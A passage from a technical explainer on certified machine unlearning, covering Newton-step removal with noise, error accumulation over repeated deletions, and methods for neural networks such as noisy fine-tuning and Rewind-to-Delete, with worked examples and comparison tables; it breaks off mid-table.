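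Each group gets its own certificate, which stays valid after later deletions, but the certificates don't add up to one guarantee for everyone who has left. They also assume that people leave independently of each other. If one user's departure prompts others to leave, those other requests would not have been made had that user never been there, so the provider has to treat them all as one group or certify them jointly. In the paper's own attacks, separate certificates did not always protect dependent requests.

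Benarroch and colleagues explicitly assume that deletion requests don't depend on the published models. They assume this partly because, as Chourasia and Shah object, the protection of a deleted record can otherwise depend on the records that stay. The new noise that the provider draws after each request doesn't make the method immune to adaptive requests, because the certificate also counts noise left over from earlier rounds, and an adaptive requester has already seen models that contain it.

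## How is the remaining influence bounded when removal is only approximate?

Approximate methods add noise to hide their remaining error, so the provider needs a proven limit on that error. The proofs are most complete for strongly convex losses, which have a single minimum and therefore only one set of weights that retraining would give. The residual gradient, which is the gradient of the retain-set loss at the unlearned model, limits how far the model's weights can be from the retrained ones. Logistic regression, the standard linear method for yes-or-no predictions, has a strongly convex loss once the provider adds a penalty on large weights.

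### The Newton update

L(w) is the total loss over the retain set R, including the penalty. Training on the full dataset D ends at weights w\* where the gradients of all the records and the penalty sum to zero. L leaves out the forget set F, so its gradient at w\* is −g, where g is the sum of the gradients of F's records at w\*.

How far the weights should move depends on the curvature. In several dimensions the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of L, describes it: a small step s changes the gradient by about Hs. To bring the gradient from −g to zero, the provider solves Hs = g and gets

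w⁻ = w\* + H⁻¹g

This is one step of Newton's method, a standard way to find a minimum.

A one-weight example shows the arithmetic. Take ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty, on the records (x, y) = (1, 2), (1, 4) and (2, 2). The loss is half the sum of the squared errors (wx − y)², plus w²/2. Its minimum is at

w\* = (2 + 4 + 4)/(1 + 1 + 4 + 1) = 10/7 ≈ 1.429

If someone deletes (1, 4), the gradient of the remaining loss is 6w − 6. At w = 10/7, the gradient is 2.571 and the curvature is 6. Newton's method subtracts 2.571/6 = 0.429, which gives w = 1. Retraining on the other two records also gives w = (2 + 4)/(1 + 4 + 1) = 1.

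The match is exact because the gradient of a squared loss is linear, so its slope is the same everywhere. Guo and colleagues therefore need no noise for least squares, and their certificate has ε = 0.

### What one step leaves behind

In logistic regression, the curvature changes as the weights w change. If the model gives a record probability p of being a "yes", that record adds x²p(1 − p) to the curvature, and p depends on w.

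Training on the records (1, yes), (1, no) and (2, yes), again with penalty w²/2, gives w\* = 0.410. Deleting (1, no) leaves a gradient of −0.601 and a curvature of 2.089 at w\*, so one Newton step moves w to 0.697, while retraining gives 0.715. The residual gradient at 0.697 is −0.032, and a second step would shrink it to about −0.0001.

In general, the residual gradient equals the step multiplied by the change in curvature along the way. A step twice as long sees roughly twice the change in curvature and also acts over twice the distance, so the residual grows with the square of the step. Guo and colleagues turn this into a bound. They assume that every input has length at most 1, that no record's gradient is longer than G, and that the second derivative of the loss changes at a rate of at most h. Their penalty is (λn/2)‖w‖², which grows with the number of records n, unlike the fixed penalty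 in the examples above. For one deleted record,

‖residual gradient‖ ≤ h(n − 1)‖s‖² ≤ 4hG²/(λ²(n − 1))

The second inequality holds because g, which here includes the deleted record's share of the penalty, has length at most 2G, and the curvature is at least λ(n − 1). The step s therefore has length at most 2G/(λ(n − 1)).

For logistic regression, G = 1 and h = 1/4, so the bound is 1/(λ²(n − 1)). With 10,001 records, the bound is 0.01 when λ = 0.1 and 100 when λ = 0.001. A bound of 100 is useless because the gradient before any correction is at most 2.

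The looseness comes from assuming the longest possible step and the worst possible data. Once the provider has computed the actual step, it can use a tighter bound:

‖residual gradient‖ ≤ h · ‖X‖ · ‖s‖ · ‖Xs‖

X is the table of retained inputs, with one record per row, and ‖X‖ is the largest factor by which X can stretch a vector. Guo and colleagues compared the worst-case and data-dependent bounds using a model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s. The worst-case bound was several orders of magnitude above the data-dependent bound, which was well above the true residual.

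The length of the step also shows which records are hard to remove. In the same experiment, the steps were longest for oddly shaped digits and shortest for typical ones.

### Hiding the residual in the training loss

Even a small residual gradient can reveal a deleted record, because its direction depends on that record. Guo and colleagues hide the gradient by adding a random term b·w to the training loss, where b is a list of random numbers, one per weight. The term has no curvature and stays in the loss after a deletion, so the Newton update keeps the same form.

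A model retrained with this term ends where the gradient of L is exactly −b. The Newton update ends where the gradient of L is u − b, with u the residual gradient. Retraining would have produced the same weights if the random draw had been b − u instead of b. To detect the deletion, an observer would have to tell which of two draws the provider made, and these are no further apart than the bound on u. Call that bound r. If each entry of b comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ = cr/ε, the certificate holds with

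δ = 1.5 · e^(−c²/2)

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, c is about 4.39, so the random numbers must have a standard deviation of 4.39 times r.

The provider can also get δ = 0 by drawing b with a density proportional to e^(−ε‖b‖/r), but this needs far more noise in large models. With d weights, the average length of b is dr/ε, compared with about √d · cr/ε for Gaussian noise. For a million weights and the c above, the δ = 0 noise is about 230 times longer.

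### A budget for repeated deletions

Each of these Newton updates corrects for the newly deleted record but not for residuals from earlier deletions. Guo and colleagues show that these residuals add up to at most Tr after T deletions, where r is the bound for one deletion. Deleting m records in one batch is quicker but less accurate, since the provider computes the curvature only once for a longer step, and the worst-case bound grows with m². For ten records in a large dataset, the batch bound is about 100 times the bound for one record, compared with 10 times if the provider deletes them one by one.

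Once the provider has chosen σ, ε and δ, the noise formula also limits the total residual to σε/c. With σ = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, this budget is 0.228. If the data-dependent bound averages 0.001 per deletion, the provider can process 228 deletions before it has to retrain from scratch with a fresh b. The provider must set the budget before training, because the proof requires a limit that does not depend on b. Deleting unusual records uses up the budget faster, and an attacker can craft records for this purpose.

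| Data | Input to the linear model | Time per deletion | Time to retrain | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten 3s and 8s | Raw images | 0.04 s | 15.6 s | 390× |
| LSUN, photographs of scenes | Features from a public network | 0.48 s | 124 s | 260× |
| SST, film reviews | Features from a public network | 0.07 s | 61.5 s | 880× |
| SVHN, house numbers | Features from a differentially private network | 0.27 s | 1.5 hours | 20,000× |

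Guo and colleagues found that supporting more than 10,000 deletions on LSUN lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. A larger σ increases the budget and a larger λ shrinks each residual, but both move the model away from the best fit.

The SVHN row combines two guarantees. The network that extracts features is differentially private, the linear model on top supports certified removal, and the total ε is the sum of their ε values. At a total ε of about 0.1, while allowing ten deletions, this combination reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

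### Noise added to the weights

The provider can instead train without noise and add it to the weights after each deletion. For this it needs to know how far the unlearned weights w⁻ can be from the retrained weights, which strong convexity provides. Between any two points a distance t apart, the gradient of a μ-strongly convex loss changes by at least μt. The gradient is zero at the retrained weights, so

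distance to the retrained weights ≤ ‖residual gradient‖/μ

In the logistic example, the penalty alone guarantees μ = 1, so the residual of 0.032 means the retrained weight is at most 0.032 away. The actual distance is 0.017. The gradient and μ must both be computed from the same version of the loss, either the total over all records or the average.

To hide a distance t, the provider adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight, with standard deviation

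σ = (t/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

Sekhari and colleagues use this formula for ε up to 1. If the residual gradient has length 0.0001 and μ is 0.01, the distance is at most 0.01, and achieving ε = 1 with δ = 0.00001 requires noise of about 0.048 per weight. In a model with a million weights, the noise vector has a length of about 48, roughly 4,800 times the distance it hides. It is this long because the provider doesn't know which directions an observer will check and has to add noise in all of them.

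If the provider scaled the noise to the measured residual, the noise level would reveal the deletion, because a retrained model has a residual of zero and would get no noise. The provider can instead fix a tolerance in advance and optimise until the residual is within it. Or it can compute the noise level from the retain set R, because both the unlearned model and its retrained reference use R. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) proves that this noise is sufficient, assuming the provider can reconstruct R. The paper also explains why differential privacy doesn't allow the same reduction in noise. Differential privacy compares datasets with no agreed common part, so noise tailored to the data could reveal which dataset the provider used.

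Sekhari and colleagues set up their algorithm so that the provider can throw the training data away. It stores only the trained weights and the Hessian. When m people ask for deletion, they supply their records again, and the provider subtracts those records' contribution from the Hessian, takes one Newton step and adds noise. If the average loss has records with curvature at least μ, gradients of length at most G and curvature that changes at a rate of at most h, then

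distance to the retrained weights ≤ 2hG²m²/(μ³n²)

With h = G = 1, μ = 0.1 and 100,000 records, deleting 100 of them leaves a distance of at most 0.002, which needs noise of about 0.01 per weight at the ε and δ above. Deleting 1,000 requires a hundred times more noise, about 0.97 per weight. The noise scales with m²/n², which is still better than the m/n scaling of plain differential privacy. However, halving the curvature μ makes the required noise eight times larger.

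The Hessian of a model with a million weights has 10¹² entries, which take up about four terabytes at four bytes each. Hessian-free methods avoid building it. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (Shang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses the conjugate gradient method, which solves Hs = g by repeatedly multiplying H by a vector. For linear models, the provider can compute these products directly from the training records without building H, but it must keep the retained data. The solution is approximate, but if the provider stops when Hs differs from g by at most μτ/8, strong convexity guarantees that the new weights are within τ/8 of those from an exact Newton step.

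### Keeping errors from piling up

Residuals accumulate in Guo and colleagues' method because each update computes the gradient only on the deleted records. A method that recomputes the gradient on all the remaining data also corrects earlier errors. *Descent-to-Delete*, by Neel and colleagues, does this with ordinary gradient descent. After each deletion, the provider starts from the previous model, takes K steps on the remaining data, and publishes the result with Gaussian noise added.

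Let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the loss. Each step shrinks the distance to the minimum by a factor of at least q = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). A deletion moves the minimum by at most 4G/(μn), as long as the dataset never falls below half its original size. If e is the error before a deletion, the error afterwards is at most

q^K · (e + 4G/(μn))

This is at most 4G/(μn) · q^K/(1 − q^K), regardless of the number of deletions. With κ = 10 and 20 steps, the limit is 1.8% of the distance that one deletion can move the minimum.

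This limit applies while the provider keeps a secret noiseless model. "Perfect" unlearning starts each update from the noisy published weights, so it needs more steps. With κ = 10, a million weights, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, Neel and colleagues' formula gives about 74 steps at the thousandth deletion. That number rises extremely slowly as deletions continue.

A loss that is convex but not strongly convex can have a flat bottom, where a single deletion may move the minimum a long way. Neel and colleagues add a penalty to such losses. A heavier penalty reduces the noise needed but makes the model fit the original loss less well. Their methods for these losses still need a secret model.

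Gradient descent is slow when κ is large. At κ = 1,000, it takes about 2,000 steps to reach the 1.8% that it reaches in 20 steps at κ = 10. Newton steps largely avoid this problem because they use the curvature in every direction.

### Models with as many weights as records

The bounds above shrink as the dataset grows, provided the number of weights stays fixed. Pandey and colleagues point out that they fail when the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of records. In ridge regression, a single record adds curvature only along its own input x. In every other direction, its only curvature comes from its share of the penalty, which is proportional to 1/n. If μ = a/n for some constant a, Sekhari and colleagues' bound becomes 2hG²m²n/a³, which grows with the dataset. Guo and colleagues' worst-case bound also grows with the dataset if the total penalty stays fixed.

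Pandey and colleagues assume that records are random, not worst-case, with inputs drawn independently from a distribution without heavy tails. They also assume that the penalty, rather than each record, provides the strong convexity. Then one Newton step with Gaussian noise meets their Gaussian definition of ε for nearly all datasets. The difference between the unlearned and retrained models' losses on new data also goes to zero as n grows, but only if the number of deleted records grows more slowly than n^(1/4).

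An earlier analysis by Zou and colleagues concluded that even one deletion takes at least two Newton steps. The disagreement comes from the noise. Zou and colleagues required δ = 0 and used noise with density proportional to e^(−ε‖b‖/r). The length of this noise grows with d instead of √d, so they needed a second step to shrink the distance the noise had to hide. In Pandey and colleagues' simulations, with 500 to 5,000 weights and an equal number of records, the error with Gaussian noise fell roughly in proportion to 1/√d. With Zou and colleagues' noise, the error after one step did not fall.

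Shang and colleagues also need only one Newton step, and they use the ordinary definition with a positive δ. So the second step becomes unnecessary mainly because Gaussian noise is allowed, rather than because of the new definition. They study how many Newton steps each deletion needs when records are deleted one at a time until a fixed fraction of the dataset is gone.

| Does the provider keep a secret noiseless model? | What the certificate covers | Newton steps per deletion | Noise per weight after T deletions, up to logarithmic factors |
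|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Each published model separately | 1 | 1/√n |
| Yes | All models published after deletions, taken together | 2 | √T/n |
| No | Each published model separately | 2 | 1/n |
| No | All models published after deletions, taken together | 3 | √T/n |

Giving up the secret model requires one more step because the noise in each published model carries over into the next update. Covering the whole sequence requires another because an observer who collects T models has T chances to spot a difference, so the noise must be √T times the level needed for one model at the same accuracy. Shang and colleagues prove that, with these noise levels and tolerances, the numbers of steps can't be reduced in the worst case.

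The experiment tested the method on logistic regression with 1,200 records, 300 weights and 300 deletions, using data with very uneven curvature. For the certificate that covers the whole sequence, gradient descent needed 125 to 132 times as much computation. After three Newton steps, the residual was still too large for 14 of 3,000 deletions.

In those cases the provider doesn't publish. The algorithm checks the residual gradient after every step and, if the permitted steps aren't enough, switches to gradient descent until the residual is below μτ. This safeguard matters because both high-dimensional analyses cover only typical random datasets, whereas Guo and colleagues' certificate covers every dataset that meets its conditions. The link between residual gradient and distance needs only strong convexity, so it still holds on an atypical dataset, but the provider would need more computation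 before publishing. Shang and colleagues assume that the order of deletions is fixed in advance and leave adaptive requests as an open problem.

### Forget sets that are not a random sample

People who ask for deletion may have a lot in common. If most of them come from one town or have the same disease, the retain set may contain few similar records, and removing their records changes the model more than removing those of the same number of random people.

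Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, relate this movement to how well the retrained model predicts the forget set. Suppose F makes up a fraction φ of the training data. Let π be the length of the average gradient of F's records at the retrained model, including the penalty. For a μ-strongly convex penalty,

distance between the original and retrained weights ≤ φπ/μ

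The ridge example shows that the effect of deleting a record depends on how well the retrained model predicts it. The retrained weight is 1, so the model predicts 1 for the deleted record (1, 4), an error of 3. The curvature of the full loss is 7, so deletion moves the weight by exactly 3/7. If the deleted record had been (1, 1), the retrained model would have predicted it perfectly, the original weight would also have been 1, and deletion would have changed nothing.

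When the minimum moves far, a plain Newton step can overshoot, because the curvature at the start says little about the curvature at the end. Doikov and Koloskova add a term to the Hessian that is proportional to the length of the current gradient. This keeps the early steps short and lets the later ones approach full Newton steps. With π now measured at the original model, they prove that reaching a distance t from the retrained weights takes a number of steps proportional to

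M · √(φπ/μ) + ln(φπ/(μt))

M measures how far the loss is from quadratic, and is 0 for squared loss and 1 for logistic loss. The number of steps gradient descent needs is a similar logarithm multiplied by the ratio of the largest possible curvature to μ, and this ratio can be in the thousands. A Newton step takes more computation than a gradient step, so Newton's method reduces computing time by a smaller factor than it reduces the number of steps.

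Doikov and Koloskova also shape the noise to the retained data, adding less in directions where the inputs vary a lot and a small change in the weights would alter many predictions. Guo and colleagues' random term has a similar effect, because adding b·w to the loss moves the minimum by about −H⁻¹b, which is small where the curvature is large. Even with this shaping, the length of the noise, measured on a scale that fits the data, still grows with √d.

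The extra noise that Guo and Cao found for unusual forget sets arises when a method takes a fixed number of steps and uses noise to hide whatever error remains. In Doikov and Koloskova's method, the provider fixes the distance t, and therefore the noise, before seeing the request. An unusual forget set then requires more steps but not more noise.

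## Do the proofs extend to neural networks?

The bounds for approximate removal divide by μ, the smallest curvature of the loss, and a neural network's loss has no positive μ. For example, the one-weight loss (w² − 1)²/4 has minima at w = −1 and w = 1, with a hump between them. At w = 0.5, the gradient is −0.375 and the curvature is −0.25. Gradient descent from there converges to 1, but a Newton step moves the weight by −1.5, to −1. The residual gradient at −1 is zero, even though the weight is 2 away from the minimum that gradient descent reaches.

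Several steps of the convex proof fail here. Retraining no longer has a single result, because runs with different random draws can end in different minima. A small residual gradient no longer guarantees that the weights are close to the retrained ones. The inverse Hessian can be arbitrarily large where the loss is nearly flat, and a Newton step can increase the loss where it curves downwards. Gradient descent also no longer always brings two runs closer together. In the example, runs that start at −0.01 and 0.01 end up 2 apart. Pandey and colleagues expect their convex proof to carry over if the new minimum stays in the same basin as the old one and the loss is strongly convex throughout that basin, but these conditions are hard to check for a large network.

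The last step of the proof still holds for neural networks, because Gaussian noise hides a distance t whatever the shape of the loss. The provider only needs another way to bound t.

### A Newton step inside a ball

Zhang and colleagues change the Newton method in two ways. During training, they keep the weights inside a ball of radius C by pulling them back whenever a gradient step takes them outside, a technique called projection. At deletion time, they add a constant λ to the curvature in every direction:

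w⁻ = w\* − (H + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(w\*)

Here L is the average loss over the retain set R, and H is its Hessian at the trained weights w\*. If λ is larger than the norm of H, then H + λI has only positive eigenvalues, so the step stays bounded. Training never uses λ, so λ doesn't remove any of the loss's minima.

Let h be the fastest rate at which the curvature changes, and let a be the smallest curvature at w\*, which is negative if the loss curves downwards in some direction. Zhang and colleagues prove that

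distance to the retrained weights ≤ 2C(hC + λ)/(λ + a)

This bound holds without convexity, but it is weak. Two models in a ball of radius C are never more than 2C apart, so a provider could claim a bound of 2C without changing the model. The theorem improves on 2C only if a is greater than hC, which requires the loss to curve strongly upwards in every direction. When the loss is nonconvex, the theorem's bound is never better than 2C.

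In the paper's measurements, C was 20 for All-CNN, a convolutional network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, so the do-nothing bound is 40.

| λ | Proven bound on the distance | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,078 | 26.51 |
| 10 | 390 | 26.18 |
| 100 | 78.5 | 26.17 |
| 1,000 | 47.0 | 26.17 |
| 10,000 | 43.8 | 26.17 |

With λ = 10,000 the update is almost zero, so 26.17 must be roughly the distance between the original and retrained models. Smaller values of λ allow longer steps, but none brings the model closer to the retrained one.

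Hiding a distance of 43.8 at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 would take noise of about 212 per weight. Zhang and colleagues added 0.001, an amount chosen to preserve accuracy, and then calculated the resulting guarantee. Its ε was between 100 and 5,000 and its δ between 0.1 and 1, where a δ of 1 guarantees nothing.

Even these figures depend on constants that nobody measured. Zhang and colleagues set h to 1 and a to 0 because practical bounds are hard to compute for real networks. For their MNIST network they used λ = 1, although the theorem requires λ to exceed the norm of the Hessian, which they measured at about 12. They argue that a smaller λ gives a looser but still valid bound. That is true for the basic bound above as long as λ + a is positive, but they assumed the value of a.

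The method estimates the inverse Hessian from the Hessians of randomly chosen records, which was 470 times faster than calculating it exactly on the MNIST network. The whole deletion process was over ten times faster than retraining. After removing 1,000 records, the networks scored within 0.7 points of retrained ones on test data: 97.4 against 97.2 on MNIST, 83.0 against 82.4 on CIFAR-10 and 92.9 against 93.3 on SVHN. But the CIFAR-10 network kept its accuracy largely because deletion had hardly changed it. It scored 87.8 on the forgotten records, compared with 88.0 before deletion and 82.7 after retraining.

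*SoK* adds that modern networks may violate the smoothness assumptions of such methods. The SVHN test used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with about 11 million weights. The slope of its ReLU units jumps at zero, so the gradient of its loss does not change smoothly.

### Noise at every step

Langevin unlearning, which Chien and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds Gaussian noise at every gradient step, in both training and deletion, and projects the weights back into a bounded region. The provider deletes a forget set by running the same procedure on R for K more steps. The loss has to be smooth but does not have to be convex.

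The noise eventually erases the influence of the starting weights. The K unlearning steps and the last K steps of retraining follow the same rule on the same data and differ only in where they start. Suppose the two sets of weights are at most 4σ apart just before each addition of noise, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each weight. Bell curves with centres 4σ apart overlap by 4.6%, so one can pair the random draws to give the runs at least a 4.6% chance of reaching identical weights at each step. Once the weights match, they stay identical. After 100 steps, the chance that they still differ is at most 1%, which gives a certificate with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01.

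The argument works without convexity, but the number of steps it needs depends on the size of the region. If the runs can be 20σ apart, the overlap falls to about 10⁻²³, and the argument needs more steps than anyone could run. It is crude and overstates the number of steps, but it shows the difficulty for large networks, where the gap between runs adds up over all the weights while σ is the noise on a single weight.

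Mu and Klabjan (2024) object in *Rewind-to-Delete* that Langevin unlearning requires noise throughout the original training, so a provider can't apply it to a model trained without that noise. Each step also needs the gradient over the whole dataset. Chien and colleagues later proved guarantees for a version that uses small random batches, but only for convex losses.

Koloskova and colleagues need neither noisy training nor any assumption about the loss. Their method, noisy fine-tuning, starts from an ordinary trained model and shrinks its weights, if necessary, to a total length of C₀. It then repeats the step

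w ← w − η · (clipped gradient + λw) + noise

The gradient comes from R, and clipping shortens it to C₁ if it is longer. The λw term, called weight decay, pulls the weights towards zero.

If this procedure is run on R from both the original model and the retrained one, the two runs start at most 2C₀ apart. Weight decay multiplies the gap by 1 − ηλ at each step. The gradients can widen the gap, but clipping limits the increase to 2ηC₁ per step, however irregular the loss is.

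The noise gradually hides the remaining difference between the two runs. Ignoring gradients and weight decay, if the runs start a distance of 1 apart and receive independent noise with standard deviation 1 at every step, their centres are still 1 apart after 100 steps. But the accumulated noise then has a standard deviation of 10, so the gap is much harder to detect.

The proof uses Rényi divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and can be converted into ε and δ. At each step, the noise masks a small shift of one run towards the other. A shift of length s adds αs²/(2σ²) to the divergence, where α is a parameter of the measure. Because this amount grows with the square of s, 100 shifts of 0.01 add one hundredth as much in total as one shift of 1. Together, the shifts must cancel the rest of the starting gap and everything the gradients add along the way.

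After the noisy phase, the provider can fine-tune on R as usual without weakening the certificate.

The guarantee here compares the unlearned model with the retrained model after an empty deletion request. In *Descend or Rewind?*, Mu and Klabjan (2025) call this a weaker guarantee and think the proof technique probably can't be extended to a comparison with ordinary retraining. Koloskova and colleagues tested their method at ε = 1, a meaningful level, but only on networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights and on a classifier added to a frozen ResNet-18. In the ResNet-18 test, the certificate covers only the classifier's own training data.

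### Going back to a checkpoint

Rewind-to-Delete adds no noise during training or the deletion steps. The provider trains for T steps of ordinary gradient descent, saves the weights from step T − K, and adds noise only to the model it publishes. To delete records, it returns to the saved weights, takes K steps on R, and adds noise again. Deletion therefore takes about K/T as many steps as full retraining.

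The proof compares this with a retraining run that starts from the same initial weights. Suppose the provider deletes m of n records and no record's gradient is longer than G. During the first T − K steps, one run uses the full data and the other only R, so at any given weights their gradients differ by at most 2mG/n. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most β, each step can also stretch the existing gap by a factor of 1 + ηβ. During the last K steps both runs use R, so no new difference enters, but the stretching continues. The result is

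distance ≤ (2mG/(βn)) · [(1 + ηβn/(n − m))^(T−K) − 1] · (1 + ηβ)^K

Suppose there are n = 100,000 records, m = 100 deletions and T = 1,000 training steps, with η = 0.01 and G = β = 1. If the loss were convex, gradient steps could not amplify the gap, and the bound would be 2ηGm(T − K)/n.

| Share of training repeated | Bound for a nonconvex loss | Bound for a convex loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42.3 | 0.02 |
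| 50% | 41.8 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 26.5 | 0.002 |
| 99% | 4.0 | 0.0002 |

In 1,000 such steps, neither run can move more than 10 from the initial weights, so the two are never more than 20 apart. The nonconvex bound doesn't improve on this limit until the provider repeats well over 90% of the training. In real networks the runs may stay much closer, since the proof assumes that every step stretches the distance between them as much as possible, but the provider has to set the noise by the bound.

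The guarantee on model quality is also weaker than for convex losses. Mu and Klabjan bound the average squared gradient over the steps, which shows that the run approaches points where the gradient is small, but not that the loss there is low. They get stronger results under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which ensures that gradient descent converges quickly to a connected set of global minima. Networks with far more weights than training examples satisfy this condition near their initial weights.

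The method is easy to add to an existing system. It stores one extra copy of the weights, and a provider that never saved this checkpoint can sometimes reconstruct it by undoing the gradient steps one by one. Each step satisfies w_t = w_(t+1) + η∇L(w_t), where L here is the loss on the full dataset. If η < 1/β, this equation has a unique solution for the earlier weights w_t. A competing method that stores a vector for each record during training took up to 88 times as long to train.

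In *Descend or Rewind?*, Mu and Klabjan extend the proof to stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small random batch at each step and is how people train most networks. They pair the two runs so that their batches match as often as possible. This bounds the average distance between the runs, but any single pair may be further apart. By Markov's inequality, the distance exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ, so the noise formula contains a factor of 1/δ. For δ = 0.00001, the provider has to add 100,000 times as much noise as it would if the same bound held for every pair of runs.

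The experiments compared rewinding with continuing to train the final model on R, the approach of Neel and colleagues. On a small network that predicted how long intensive-care patients would stay in hospital, rewinding moved the weights towards the retrained model. Continued training moved them away from both the original and the retrained model, and it improved predictions even for the deleted patients. With a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of faces, continued training barely changed the model, which seemed stuck where the loss was already flat. Rewinding lowered accuracy on the deleted photographs but not on the others, although the weights came no closer to the retrained ones. Because these runs had no noise, they test rewinding but don't test the certificate.

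### Noise in one block at a time

Noisy fine-tuning becomes destructive as networks grow. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, work out the least noise that Koloskova and colleagues' proof allows. When λC₀ is less than C₁, it is

σ² ≥ η(2 − ηλ) · (2α/ε_R) · (2 − λC₀/C₁) · C₀C₁

where ε_R is the permitted Rényi divergence. Extra steps can't bring the noise below this level, though a different proof might.

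The paper's settings for ViT-Tiny, an image transformer with about 5.5 million weights, show how large this noise is. For ε = 50 and δ = 0.00001, the formula gives noise of about 0.054 per weight. The noise vector added at every step then has length 125, while the starting gap it has to hide is 0.25. For ε = 1, the noise is about 1.65 per weight. In a test on CIFAR-10, standard noisy fine-tuning cut ViT-Tiny's accuracy from 88% to below 20%, and 300 further training steps didn't restore it.

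Dolgova and Stich split the space of weights into k perpendicular subspaces, or blocks. They fine-tune one block at a time with noise, keeping the others frozen, and then fine-tune the whole network without noise.

The certificate still holds because the blocks' Rényi divergences add up. Each block gets 1/k of the budget, which alone would require more noise. But each block also contains only about 1/k of the weights, so its parts of the starting gap and the gradient are shorter by a factor of about √k. These effects cancel, so σ stays the same. However, the noise vector at each step is √k times shorter, and the network can partly adapt before the next block receives its noise.

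| Test | ε | Standard noisy fine-tuning | Block by block | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all 5s deleted | 75 | 14.2% | 88.1% | 89.3% |
| MNIST, all 5s deleted | 90 | 34.8% | 88.5% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, one class deleted, average over ten classes | 165,000 | – | 83.8% | 85.3% |

The test sets evidently still contain the deleted class, so even retrained models reach at most about 90% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, block-wise deletion took 48 seconds and retraining took 44 minutes. These runs appear to use ResNet-18, for which the paper lists the ε of 165,000. When a random tenth of CIFAR-10 was deleted from ViT-Tiny with four blocks, accuracy fell to 41.7% during the noisy phase at ε = 50, then recovered to 89.9%. At ε = 30, it fell to 20.6% and recovered to 89.3%. Final accuracy changed little across block counts from 2 to 32.

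The accuracy is impressive, but the certificates guarantee almost nothing. At ε = 30, the certificate allows an outcome to be ten trillion times more likely after unlearning than under the reference, and at ε = 165,000 it rules out nothing of practical importance.

The certificates also depend on an estimate. Dolgova and Stich replace the worst-case starting gap of 2C₀ with the distance they expect between the original and retrained models when both use the same random draws. They estimate this distance from ten pairs of training runs for each type of deletion. Ten pairs are enough to establish, with 95% confidence, only that the largest observed distance covers at least 74% of future cases, far below the reliability that δ = 0.00001 implies. If the estimate is too low, the provider can recalculate ε without repeating the deletion. Doubling the distance raises an ε of 50 to about 140.

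### The price of covering every starting model

Dolgova and Stich had reason to give up the worst-case gap, because under Koloskova and colleagues' certificate the provider needs as many steps from a trained model as from an untrained one with random weights. The certificate holds for any two starting models in the ball, which contains both kinds, and the number of steps doesn't depend on which model the provider starts from.

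Suppose an unlearning method takes a trained network and, after a fixed number of steps, returns an accurate model 99% of the time. If its certificate holds for any starting weights, then at ε = 1 the same steps run from random weights return an inaccurate model with probability at most 2.7% + 2δ. The method can therefore train an accurate network from scratch, and if it took far fewer steps than retraining, it would be a faster way to retrain. So an unlearning method with a guarantee this broad can hardly be much faster than the best available retraining.

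The argument assumes, as Dolgova and Stich acknowledge, that training a network to succeed 97.3% of the time takes about as long as training one to succeed 99% of the time. If the last bit of reliability took up most of the training time, unlearning could still be much faster than retraining to the full standard. They therefore describe the result as a tension rather than an impossibility theorem. The result also weakens as ε grows. At ε = 5, the limit on failures from random weights is 148%, which rules nothing out, so a loose certificate can take little compute to achieve.

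The same reasoning applies to Zhang and colleagues' bound, which depends on the size of the ball and hardly at all on how the model was trained. If it gave a small ε and good accuracy, a single Newton step would come close to training a network from random weights. The reasoning doesn't apply to Rewind-to-Delete, whose guarantee covers only runs that share their initial weights, but that guarantee has to allow for how far the runs could diverge in the worst case. It also doesn't apply when the starting distance is estimated, but then the certificate is only as good as the estimate. Stability theory can supply proven distances for smooth losses and some shallow networks, but no general formula covers all architectures and training methods.

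### The methods side by side

All these methods need access to the retain set at deletion time.

| Method | Main assumptions | Where the noise goes | What else the provider stores | Largest model tested | ε used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton step (Zhang and colleagues) | Smooth gradient and curvature with known constants; weights in a ball; large enough λ | Once, after deletion | Trained weights | ResNet-18 | 100–5,000, with δ of 0.1–1 |
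| Langevin unlearning (Chien and colleagues) | Smooth loss; weights in a bounded region; noisy original training | Every step of training and deletion | Current weights | – | – |
| Noisy fine-tuning (Koloskova and colleagues) | None about the loss; clipped weights and gradients | Every deletion step | Trained weights | 20,000 weights, or a classifier on a frozen ResNet-18 | 1 |
| Rewind-to-Delete (Mu and Klabjan) | Smooth loss; bounded gradients; full-batch training | Once after training, once after deletion | An earlier checkpoint | ResNet-18 | At most 1 in the theorem |
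| Stochastic Rewind-to-Delete (Mu and Klabjan) | Smooth loss; gradients bounded, or limited on average | Once after training, once after deletion | An earlier checkpoint | ResNet-18 | At most 1 in the theorem; main comparison without noise |
| Block-wise noisy fine-tuning (Dolgova and Stich) | Clipped gradients; a reliable estimate of the starting distance | Every noisy step, in one block only | Trained weights and the division into blocks | ResNet-18 | 30–90; 165,000 for ResNet-18 |

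## Can a deleted record still matter when the residual gradient is zero?

A deleted record can still matter if the loss is nonconvex. A residual gradient of zero means that the model is at a flat point of the loss on the retain set R, usually a minimum, but forgetting requires that the model not depend on the forget set F. A strongly convex loss has only one minimum, which R determines, so a zero residual gradient guarantees forgetting. A nonconvex loss can have many minima, and F may have determined which one training reached.

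A model with one weight is enough to show this. Suppose the retain-set loss is (w² − 1)², which has minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum at 0. The deleted record adds −0.6w to the loss, which pushes w upwards. Training starts at w = −0.1 and takes small gradient steps.

| Procedure | Starts at | Data used | Ends at | Residual gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | −0.1 | All records | 1.07 | 0.6 |
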